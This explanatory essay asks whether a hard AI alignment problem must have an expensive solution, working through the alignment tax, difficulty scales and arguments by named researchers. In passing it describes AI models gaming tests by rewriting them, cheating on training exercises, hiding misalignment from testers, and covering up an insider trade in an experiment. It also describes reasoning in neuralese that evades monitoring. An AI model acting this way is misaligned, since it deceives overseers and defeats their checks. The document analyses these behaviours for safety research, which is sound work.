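# Does a hard AI alignment problem require an expensive solution?

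## What "hard" and "expensive" mean in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It is a different problem from making the system capable. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned, rather than unskilled, if it could fix a faulty program but instead rewrites the tests so that the program passes.

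Developers today align their systems mostly through extra training. They first train a large language model to predict text (pretraining), which makes it knowledgeable but not particularly helpful. Then they train it further on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This extra training takes staff, computing power and time, and it can make the model slightly worse at some tasks. All of this counts towards the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one.

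Nobody knows how large the alignment tax will be for systems far more capable than today's. The difficulty of finding a solution is separate from the expense of using it. A drug can take forty years to discover and then cost pennies a pill, while a bodyguard requires no research but costs a salary every year. This weakens the common argument that alignment is a hard problem, so the solution will be expensive, so developers will not adopt it unless a law makes them. A hard problem does not necessarily have an expensive solution, and how closely difficulty and expense go together in alignment is an open question.

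### What the tax consists of

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the talk, he worried that making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants might conflict with making it competent. Without such a conflict, nobody would have a reason to compromise on alignment.

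"Tax" is a slightly misleading word, since money is only part of it. *Alignment Tax*, markovial's wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also includes developers' time, extra compute and lost performance. At one end of the entry's range, the tax is zero, so the aligned system performs just as well and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other end, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none.

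The link between difficulty and expense depends most on when a cost is incurred and how often. Discovery cost is the one-off research effort and time needed to find a working method. Running cost is what a known method costs each time somebody trains or uses a system. Delay cost is what a developer loses by releasing later than it could have.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, instead divided the tax by what the developer gives up.

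A performance tax is a loss of performance against the unaligned baseline. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra compute the aligned model needs when it runs to match that baseline. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs four tries, but only on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (Counting only the extra tries, as in the first case, would give 30%.) The tax can be negative if alignment training improves the model's scores.

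Development taxes cover researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. This tax falls into two of the categories above. Working out how to train on human ratings was a discovery cost that OpenAI does not have to pay again, while collecting ratings for the next model is a running cost. Most of the tax did not depend on the size of the model, so it would have been a smaller share of a bigger model's development cost. Leike adds that if a method exists that works at any level of capability, the whole cost of finding it is a one-time development cost.

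The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one, and it creates a delay cost. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and the process later took about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to continue indefinitely, since the same techniques at some point stop working on more capable models. Developers must then either wait for new research or release the model without it. A long search for a method therefore adds to the delay cost only if developers wait for it.

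How much tax a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. A developer can accept a much higher tax on systems it uses internally. Suppose a company uses AI systems to do alignment research, and that this work would cost 1% of the development budget of its next model. A 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget. The cost stays that low only if the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

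Christiano describes two ways to respond to the tax. The first is to reduce it, either by making kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align competitive, or by making the algorithms that developers already use easier to align. The second is to find companies and governments willing to pay it. In a summary posted under Christiano's *ai alignment landscape*, an outline of the same 2019 talk, the researcher Rohin Shah puts part of AI policy work in the second group because it improves the world's ability to pay.

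Developers might adopt a safety method voluntarily, or a law or binding agreement might make all relevant developers bear its cost together. Voluntary adoption is plausible if the alignment tax is low, but a high tax probably requires a mandate.

### What the difficulty scale measures

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described a spectrum of possible worlds in which alignment ranges from very easy to impossible. In between, it might be as hard as building a steam engine or solving P versus NP, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turned this spectrum into a scale, with each level defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

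| Level | Technique that would be enough | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Systems do the common-sense version of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Ratings by AI systems cover cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | AI tools help people supervise work they could not judge alone |
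| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Aligned systems help to invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability | Overseers look inside the model for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Researchers study contained systems that defeat the earlier methods |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Experiments are useless or too dangerous |
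| 9 | A new paradigm | Developers abandon deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | None | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The scale has two thresholds. Above level 3, good behaviour in front of human evaluators is no longer sufficient evidence of alignment, because a system may have learned to look good to them. This can lead to hidden failure, in which misalignment does not show in testing or ordinary use until it does serious harm. Above level 7, systems gain capability so suddenly that earlier alignment methods become obsolete.

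The numbers only rank the levels by difficulty, so level 8 need not be twice as hard as level 4. *Ten Levels* tentatively places large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. It places the methods used in 2023 somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

The scale ranks techniques by which ones solve everything the earlier ones solve and more. It does not strictly rank them by cost or by how much research they need. *Ten Levels* allows that interpretability might prove easier to develop than scalable oversight, although it sits higher on the scale. Its formal definition of difficulty, "the degree of complexity and effort required" to guide a system well enough, also combines the effort of finding a method with the effort of applying it, which must be separated to answer the question of cost. Difficulty is better defined as the amount of research it takes to find an adequate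 solution, meaning a method that brings the risk of catastrophe from a given system below a stated level.

How hard the problem is under that definition depends on what counts as "adequate." A method that stays reliable however intelligent the system becomes may be very hard to find, or may not exist. A lower standard is a method good enough for a system that can itself do alignment research, and *Ten Levels* cites Leike as someone who thinks this is the standard that matters.

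A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, does tie level to cost. It argues that discovery cost rises with level, so that the same amount of progress takes much more investment at level 7 than at level 3. It also expects the cost of verification, or finding out whether a method has worked, to rise exponentially. A good score on a truthfulness test is enough at low levels, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations of deployment, backed by interpretability tools, may give a false sense of security. Each new system may need such checks again, in which case difficulty would raise running cost as well. The article presents this as an expectation and doesn't measure any costs. A reader's comment gives a reason for doubt: constitutional AI is more complicated than training on human ratings, but it may not be much harder to apply, because AI does much of the rating. The reply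 concedes that the cost curve assumed no help from AI.

### Four combinations and an invented example

Alignment could be easy and cheap, which is roughly the world of levels 1 to 3, where developers already have what they need and the main danger is carelessness. It could be easy and expensive, if a method is available now but adds expense to every use, as when a human expert must approve each action an AI system takes. It could be hard and cheap, if the method takes years to find but then fits into ordinary training. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which compares alignment proposals by performance, cost and date, describes one family of proposals that comes close to this. It judges that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would sacrifice little performance and add little expense, but would probably be slow to get right. Finally, alignment could be hard and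 expensive, if years of research produce a method that still requires, say, months of inspection for every new model.

Two invented methods illustrate the two mixed cases. Method X takes three years and $20 billion to find, then adds 0.5% to a developer's compute costs. Method Y is available today and triples the cost of every use. In this example, both methods are adequate, and there are five developers of equal size, each spending $10 billion a year on computing power to serve customers.

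Once X exists and anyone may use it, the developer pays $50 million a year for it. A slightly more trustworthy product could earn that back, and rivals who skip X could charge only slightly less, so developers would probably adopt X voluntarily. Y costs the same developer an extra $20 billion every year, while X costs the whole world that much only once. In Leike's terms, Y is a performance tax of 200%, and even 10% might be too much. A developer that adopted Y alone would have to charge far more than its rivals or run at a loss, so Y needs either a mandate or a use sheltered from market competition, such as systems that do internal alignment research. If those systems took up 1% of a development budget before the tax, Y would raise their share to 3%.

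X is the harder of the two methods, but it would be much easier to persuade developers to use it. The difficulty comes earlier, in deciding who pays for the search. If one developer spends the $20 billion and publishes the result, the other four pay only to run X. Split five ways, the search costs $4 billion each, and each developer does best if the others cover its share. A company might still go ahead alone if it could keep the method secret, or if it expected safer products to earn the money back. Otherwise the money has to come from a government, a philanthropist or a joint project. The example also makes X look easier to fund than it would be, because it fixes the cost in advance. Real funders would not know whether the search would take three years or thirty, or whether X existed at all.

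A developer that holds back its new system for the three years until X arrives also bears the cost of the delay, which could exceed the cost of the research. If it doesn't wait, it runs an unaligned system in the meantime. Using Y as a stopgap would cost this one developer $60 billion over the three years.

### The two positions and what turns on them

Some researchers expect alignment to be inexpensive to apply, because customers and developers want reliable, obedient systems anyway. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, from 2024, says that the significant tax alignment researchers have long predicted now looks increasingly unlikely. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, describes the related view that safety will "take care of itself" as developers put more resources into it, but he finds only some truth in this view. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*,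 from January 2026, thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, which is a judgement about how hard alignment is, not how expensive.

Others expect that adequate safety for very capable systems will require slow, constrained or verified designs that no developer would choose on its own, because methods that work for today's models will not be enough for their successors. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still argues the claim in his title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), sees alignment improving with capability, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. Neither claims that the eventual solution must be expensive. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, comes closer to addressing expense. He estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall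 to 7%, given significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

What alignment researchers should work on now depends on which position is right. If hard problems can have cheap solutions, their time is best spent looking for methods like X and pushing the tax towards zero, so that developers adopt the methods without a law. If adequate methods will stay expensive, somebody has to develop methods like Y now, before any customer will pay for them. A government that decided to require safer systems, perhaps after an accident, could only require what engineers had already built and tested.

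Hedging between the two also has risks. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that improving a method too weak for the real problem can make systems more capable while hiding their failures. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would see the same work on cheap methods as progress.

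## Arguments that a hard problem needs an expensive solution

The simplest argument for expecting safe AI to be expensive is that alignment is an extra requirement. Like most arguments for this conclusion, it does not start from how hard alignment is, and it would apply just as well if alignment were easy.

### The constraint argument

A developer that wants the best possible system can choose from every design within its budget. A developer that wants the best aligned system can choose only from part of that range. The argument runs:

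1. Every aligned system that a developer could build is one of the systems it could build.
2. The best member of a part cannot beat the best member of the whole.
3. Therefore the best aligned system is at most as good as the best system of any kind.

In symbols, let *S* be the full range of systems, *A* the aligned ones among them, and *v*(*s*) the value of a system *s* to the developer after costs. Then

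tax = max{*v*(*s*) : *s* in *S*} − max{*v*(*s*) : *s* in *A*} ≥ 0.

The argument is valid, and it fits the wiki entry by markovial, where the best case is no tax. But it does not establish how large the tax is. If the best system of any kind is worth 100, the inequality holds whether the best aligned system is worth 99.9 or 5. The inequality also does not depend on how hard alignment is, since both maximum values would be the same even if researchers needed a century to find the best member of *A*.

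A constraint puts a developer at a disadvantage only if it rules out the system the developer would otherwise have chosen. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If it plans billions of years ahead, it might calculate that killing everyone is worthwhile for the paperclips it could make afterwards. No customer today would pay for planning that far ahead, so a developer that limits its systems to shorter plans gives up almost nothing.

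The formula also compares the best system in *S* with the best aligned one, but real developers have not found the best system in *S*. Suppose a developer sells a system worth 60, when the best possible system is worth 100 and the best aligned one 95. Switching to the best aligned system would gain the developer 35, even though the tax in the formula is 5. According to *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, something like this happened with language models. After pretraining alone, they were nearly useless for most commercial work, and the training that narrowed what they would write made them valuable.

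Readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised two good objections to taking much comfort from such gains. One pointed out that training on human ratings aims both to make the model helpful and to stop it from doing harm. This reader expected the model to become more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness. The training as a whole can therefore improve capability even if the safety part reduces it. Another reader noted that money spent on alignment could have gone elsewhere. The developer at 60 gains by moving to 95, but if the same money would have taken it to 100, choosing the aligned system still leaves it 5 points lower. The authors replied that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. That is possible, but a competent developer would then adopt those techniques anyway, so they would no longer count as an extra cost of safety.

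A third reader argued that an agent must do worse at its own goal if it also has to serve somebody else's. This is the constraint argument again, but here the developer loses only if it wanted the agent to pursue that goal.

The tax has a floor of zero only because the formula compares aligned systems with systems of any kind. If the comparison is with unaligned systems only, the tax can be negative, because the best system overall may be an aligned one. So the constraint argument supports only the conclusion that a developer that has already found its best option cannot gain by adding a restriction. An argument for a large tax also has to explain what the restriction rules out.

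### The hidden-failure argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, offered an explanation in an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His subject is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As premises and a conclusion, his argument looks like this:

1. A very capable misaligned system may realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to.
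2. Developers therefore cannot find the most dangerous errors by testing a system and fixing what goes wrong.
3. Without that feedback, assurance (evidence strong enough to justify relying on the system) has to come from somewhere else, such as extra time, independent safeguards or a design that people can inspect.
4. All of these cost something that a less careful developer saves.
5. Therefore an adequately safe system costs more than an unsafe one.

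Unlike the constraint argument, this one gives a reason why the tax might be large. Testing is an expensive way to rule out rare disasters, even when the system isn't trying to hide its flaws. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 3,000 trials without a failure would show a rate below about one in a thousand. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore rely on analysis, redundancy and knowledge of how parts fail.

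Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the aviation target as an analogy for the evidence that alignment needs, but not as a number to copy, because AI has no comparable record of accidents and no settled list of ways to fail. Ordinary AI research shows that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions that nobody tested. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can provide full assurance for a general-purpose system. Deception makes test results even less reliable, since the 3/*n* rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that can tell the two apart may pass a million trials only because it recognises that it is being tested.

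Developers could instead stack several safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, including early deception and sudden jumps in capability. The methods that are cheap to add to current models, such as training on human or AI ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses because they build on the same training process. The two high-tax methods did not share these weaknesses. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person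 breaks every task into parts that weaker AI systems can handle. If that pattern is right, a developer who combines cheap methods gains little redundancy.

The comparison rests on the researchers' judgement, not experiments, and it includes a partial exception. Dung and Mai class representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, as cheap fine-tuning, yet it escapes most of the weaknesses that the other cheap methods share. They suggest combining it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. On paper, both methods would fail only if a system learned the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaved dangerously in new situations. Nobody knows whether the two methods work together, or whether developers could afford debate at full scale. The comparison therefore does not show that independent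 safeguards have to be expensive, though they may be.

Kokotajlo's examples of sacrifices for safety vary greatly in size. He compares AI with cars: a safe car has seat belts and airbags, so a manufacturer that spends nothing on safety cannot build one. Similarly, he thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. This would be true even if alignment added only a week, and it is the constraint argument applied to time instead of performance. The comparison with cars even favours the other side, since a seat belt adds little to the price of a car. Engineers could also learn from crashes which belts worked, whereas AI developers would lack such feedback if the hidden-failure argument is right.

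He has other reasons for his estimate of how much time alignment would add. He expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different architecture. He thinks these interruptions would add more than a few months in total.

Kokotajlo also describes a possible choice between two ways for a model to reason. Current models work through long problems largely in written text, which people can read. He compares such a model to someone who keeps forgetting everything and must rely on their own notes, and who would therefore struggle to carry out a complicated secret plan. A model could instead pass its internal states directly to its later self, a method researchers call neuralese. If neuralese were five times more efficient but defeated the methods for keeping a model aligned, a careful developer who avoided it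 would need five times the compute to keep up, a performance tax of 400%.

The fivefold figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The delay it implies depends on how fast the developer's effective computing power grows. The delay would be about a year and a half if that power tripled every year, and about eight months if it grew tenfold every year. The penalty would last only until somebody found a way to monitor neuralese.

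Kokotajlo's last example is the cheapest to fix. Some of the programming exercises that companies use for training are impossible to solve honestly, so a model gets rewarded on them only if it cheats. Companies look for these exercises and remove them, but he says this work is not their highest priority because they are racing each other. If he is right, developers neglect even inexpensive fixes that slow them down. That counts against the forecast in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* that competition between AI companies would quickly settle into a slow and comfortable oligopoly that could absorb small taxes.

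The hidden-failure argument is weakest where it infers that assurance will be expensive. Hidden failures make a good check hard to find, but they don't determine what the check costs once somebody has found it. Suppose researchers discovered a reliable way to read a model's intentions from its internal states, and a scan took an hour. Assurance would then be cheap, even though the problem had been very hard. To conclude that safety must stay expensive, Kokotajlo must also claim that no cheap check will be available when developers need one.

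People also dispute the premise about concealment. Kokotajlo debated the economist Ege Erdil in November 2026, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) lists among their main disagreements how much we can infer about much more powerful systems from the mostly good behaviour of current ones. If we can infer a lot, ordinary testing provides more assurance than the argument implies.

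### The time argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument about delay nearly a decade earlier, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He compared two projects to build very advanced AI, with similar computing power and the same knowledge of how to make AI capable. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By that estimate, if the reckless project needs two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if the reckless project needs ten, the careful one needs at least twelve.

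The argument is that a project that aligns its system will finish later than one that does not, because alignment adds work and some of that work has to happen in sequence. The added work includes building monitoring tools, testing for longer and getting more changes approved. A project cannot make up the time spent on sequential steps by hiring more people.

Yudkowsky supported the 50% figure with comparisons. Engineers check a space probe far more thoroughly than a machine they can repair. NASA produced almost error-free software for some projects at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would probably work much faster on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable. These cases show that strict reliability often adds more than 50% to the cost. But Yudkowsky chose them because failure in them is serious or irreversible, so they are good evidence about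 alignment only if alignment resembles them.

Yudkowsky wrote that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% more development time in practice. His argument is that extra work causes delay, which requires only that alignment is not trivial, so it would also hold at the lower levels of the difficulty scale.

The comparison also doesn't specify when the alignment research happens. Both projects start with the same knowledge about capabilities, but the careful one may still have to invent its alignment methods, which would add to its delay. If other researchers have already published the methods, only the building and testing remain. OpenAI similarly reused earlier work to align its later models faster than it had aligned GPT-3.

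In 2017 Yudkowsky also argued that much of the expense of safety comes from not understanding the system well enough. Without a deep understanding, a project does not know which part of its system is closest to failing, so it has to strengthen every part. Roman builders, for instance, made some of their bridges so much stronger than necessary that the bridges still stand two thousand years later.

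Yudkowsky's later work fits that reading. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he imagined receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. With it, he thought, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing ideas to the ReLU, a function used in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU took decades to discover and popularise, even though it is simpler than the function it replaced, the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers.

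Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that alignment is hard, expects the eventual solution to be simple. He thinks the problem is so dangerous because researchers have to get it right on the "first critical try," since a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks that anyone who could get the risk of total extinction clearly below 100% could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. If that is right, most of the effort goes into finding any method that works, and making it safer afterwards takes fairly little.

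Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic about solving alignment. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him saying that a six-month moratorium would not be enough to close the gap. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people would probably solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer if they had three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter. In an August 2026 debate, written up in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the alignment organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

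This is a problem for the idea that developers can gain assurance by taking more time. Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that extra time would help. He doubts that a decade of purely human research would be enough, but thinks a huge number of fast, human-level and reliably aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a long delay could be enormously expensive and still fail, and an expensive solution is no more certain to exist than a cheap one.

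### When "hard" means "slow" by definition

Some writers connect difficulty to expense by using the same measure for both. One forum essay takes the number of years humanity would need to build an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety. The essay divides this by the number of years until AGI arrives in the world as it is. It calls this ratio the alignment tax and also uses it to measure how hard alignment is.

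On this measure, people who dismiss the problem expect a ratio of about 1. The essay puts the leading AI companies' expectations at around 1.1 to 1.5, and those of many researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute at 2 or more. Because "hard" now means "slow," a hard problem involves a long delay by definition. But very different worlds can have the same ratio. In the invented worlds below, AGI would arrive in ten years if nobody waited for safety.

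| World | Years to a trusted system | Ratio | Extra cost of the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-year search, begun when AGI arrives, finds a cheap method | 20 | 2 | Almost none |
| The same ten-year search begins today | 10 | 1 | Almost none |
| A known method doubles the time needed to build any system | 20 | 2 | The same delay again |
| The first system is safe, but confirming this takes ten years | 20 | 2 | Little, if the evidence carries over |

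The search is equally hard in the top two worlds, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1 because researchers start earlier. In the third world, no research is needed, yet the ratio is still 2. The ratio can also change while the alignment problem stays the same. A ten-year delay gives a ratio of 2 if AGI is ten years away, but only 1.25 if it is forty years away.

The ratio is useful to a government deciding whether to stop AI development, which needs to know how long the stop would last. It is much less useful for judging whether developers would adopt a method voluntarily, because it combines the costs of discovery, running and assurance in one number.

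A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* reached a similar result by defining the tax differently. This reader counts a method towards the tax only if its capability gains do not offset its drawbacks. Even if 90% of alignment methods did offset their drawbacks, the other 10% would make up the tax. Under this definition the tax cannot be negative, whatever researchers discover.

### Hard to find and cheap to use

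The main reply to all these arguments is that a solution can take great effort to find but be very inexpensive to use. ReLU is a small example. Public-key cryptography is a better test because it is also a security technology whose failures can stay hidden.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that anybody could listen to. The RSA system, which followed a year later, relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product was extremely slow by any method known at the time. People took centuries to find the idea, and computers now use its descendants whenever they open a secure web page. When Google made encrypted connections the default for Gmail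 in 2010, Google engineer Adam Langley reported that encryption took less than 1% of the processing load on the machines that handled them, and that Google needed no additional machines.

This was possible because cryptographers could use the same method everywhere, could check it, and did not have to invent a new one each time computers improved.

The method transfers easily because the mathematics is the same whether the message is a love letter or a bank payment. Nobody yet knows of an alignment method that transfers this easily. The ideal method would turn any AI system into an equally capable aligned one for a small, fixed amount of extra work. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings, thinks current methods fall well short of this. He expects better grading of models' work, and fixes for the ways they cheat, to help for the next few generations of models (Patel,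 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

Checking a cipher is less straightforward, because a broken one looks just like a sound one to its users. German forces kept trusting their Enigma machines while the Allies read their messages. Modern cryptographers publish their methods and let anyone try to break them for years before anything important depends on them. This scrutiny is expensive, but it is needed once per method rather than for every message. Individual programs still need checking, because a programmer can implement a sound method badly. Cryptography therefore shows that hidden failures do not always lead to high running costs.

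The same approach may not work for alignment. Breaking a cipher in a public trial harms nobody, and the same attack would have worked just as well in real use. *AGI Ruin* argues that some alignment problems will first appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a system may have no reason to plot against its developers until it is capable enough to succeed. Researchers could then spend years attacking weaker systems without finding these problems.

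Cryptographers have also had to reinvent some of their methods. Users have had to lengthen their keys as computers and methods of attack improved, and a large quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024, after a public competition that took most of a decade. Still, the original ideas lasted for nearly fifty years despite enormous growth in computing power. The expense of alignment depends greatly on whether developers can solve it once or have to keep solving it. If each alignment method stopped working within a year or two, when the next generation of AI arrived, developers would have to pay the discovery cost again each time, making it a running cost.

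Cryptography shows that a hard problem can have a cheap solution, but it doesn't show how likely alignment is to have one. Some other hard problems have solutions that stay expensive. For example, learning to send people into orbit was hard, and every crewed launch still costs a lot.

### Easy to specify and expensive to use

Dung and Mai provide the opposite case. AI systems at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, so a rule to build nothing more capable would prevent one. The rule is simple to state and requires no research. But it would mean giving up everything that later systems can do, so Dung and Mai call the cost prohibitive and expect many developers to ignore the rule. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but useless. Building a sponge would also do nothing to stop a competitor from building something dangerous six months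 later.

The usual definition of the alignment tax makes it easy to miss what the developer gives up under this proposal. An aligned 2010-level system need not cost more than an unaligned one, so the tax could be close to zero even though the developer could otherwise have built a more capable system. The proposal is a form of capability restraint, in which developers deliberately build weaker systems or build them later.

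### The premise that connects the two

How hard a solution is to find doesn't determine how expensive it is. Public-key cryptography was hard to find but is cheap to use, and staying at 2010-level AI would be very expensive even though it needs no research. An argument that a hard alignment problem needs an expensive solution must therefore also assume that, when developers need an adequate method, every one available to them will be costly to run or will delay them a long time.

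The most plausible support for that premise is a deadline. Suppose a cheap method takes fifteen years to find. If the systems that need it are twenty years away, developers will have it in time and the running cost will be small. If those systems are three years away, developers must then wait another twelve years, use an expensive substitute or go ahead without an adequate method. The problem is equally hard in both cases. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and his pessimism comes largely from expecting superintelligence within a few years.

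Extra money shortens the search for a solution only if researchers can work in parallel. If each of three steps takes five years and depends on the result of the one before, a thousand more researchers will not produce the answer sooner. AI might still shorten the search by doing each step faster. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that Irving thinks theoretical work on alignment may be unusually easy to automate, because AI systems can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. If Irving is right, alignment could be hard by human standards and still be solved cheaply before the deadline.

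## Arguments that developers will want alignment anyway

One argument against the need for an expensive solution is that alignment is part of what customers pay for. The arguments for an expensive solution assume instead that developers add safety for other people's benefit. If customers do pay for alignment, developers will look for alignment methods even if no law requires it, and the alignment tax will be small or even negative.

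### Alignment as a capability

One argument is that doing what people ask is another capability, like translation or arithmetic, and developers have the same commercial reason to improve it. If a customer asks a coding assistant to fix a program and it rewrites the tests so that they pass, the customer has not got what they paid for, whether or not the assistant could have fixed the program.

Buyers may value alignment above capability. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* points out that people often, and rationally, give up some capability and generality for reliability. A company that wants software to process its invoices would probably prefer a less capable system that gets them right to a more capable one that occasionally makes up a payment.

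The forum post *Want to win the AGI race* advised ambitious developers to solve alignment if they want to win. One reader agreed that safety serves the companies' commercial interests but was uneasy about making that the message.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the advice describes what has already happened. He says the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that takes a model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage, while a second model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as capabilities rose. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress but calls xAI "a different story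 altogether." xAI faced the same competition, which weakens his argument. He also warns that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

This claim covers only part of alignment, because customers can compare products only on behaviour that somebody has checked. Alignment, by definition, also includes what a system does when nobody is checking.

### Three versions of "alignment by default"

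People use the phrase "alignment by default" for at least three different versions of the idea that the alignment problem will be solved without special effort.

The boldest version of the argument is that ordinary training is enough. Developers label their data as well as they can, use whatever tools they have, and end up with an aligned system. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso holds roughly this view. If he is right, the alignment tax is no more than what developers already spend.

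A more cautious version is that ordinary market incentives are enough. Training may leave dangerous faults, but companies will find and fix them because faulty products lose customers. The tax could then be quite large, as long as customers pay for it. *Senses of Alignment By Default* attributes this view to the policy analyst Dean Ball and, more tentatively, to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Both attributions should be treated with some caution because the essay is unsigned and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing. Rinehart takes a similar position but considers it an open question whether safety work can keep pace.

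The third version is that markets miss some failures, but ordinary regulation, such as liability law, safety standards and audits, catches the rest. *Senses of Alignment By Default* names nobody who holds this view but considers it fairly credible, particularly if AI develops slowly and there are clear warning signs. The essay's version also relies on social norms and on safety concerns among the companies' own employees. However, a binding safety standard is a mandate, so people who rely on one accept that developers would not adopt every necessary method voluntarily, and they disagree with the pessimists about how drastic the mandate must be.

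The essay also describes a stronger claim than any of these, that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to behave well whatever developers do. It says that the psychologist Steven Pinker appears to hold this view and that the evidence for it is weak.

### The case that ordinary training is enough

Developers train models with rewards that only approximate what they want, so many researchers expected harder training to produce systems that pursue the reward at people's expense. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso starts from the claim that this prediction has failed, and that models have become both more capable and better at following their developers' intentions.

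Garriga-Alonso argues that the best-known examples of bad behaviour are less worrying than they look. In one experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal insider trade and covered it up. He points out that its simulated colleagues had almost invited it to do so. One warned of a downturn and added that everybody was counting on the model. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost disappeared. He concludes that the model had misread what people wanted, a mistake that should become rarer as models improve.

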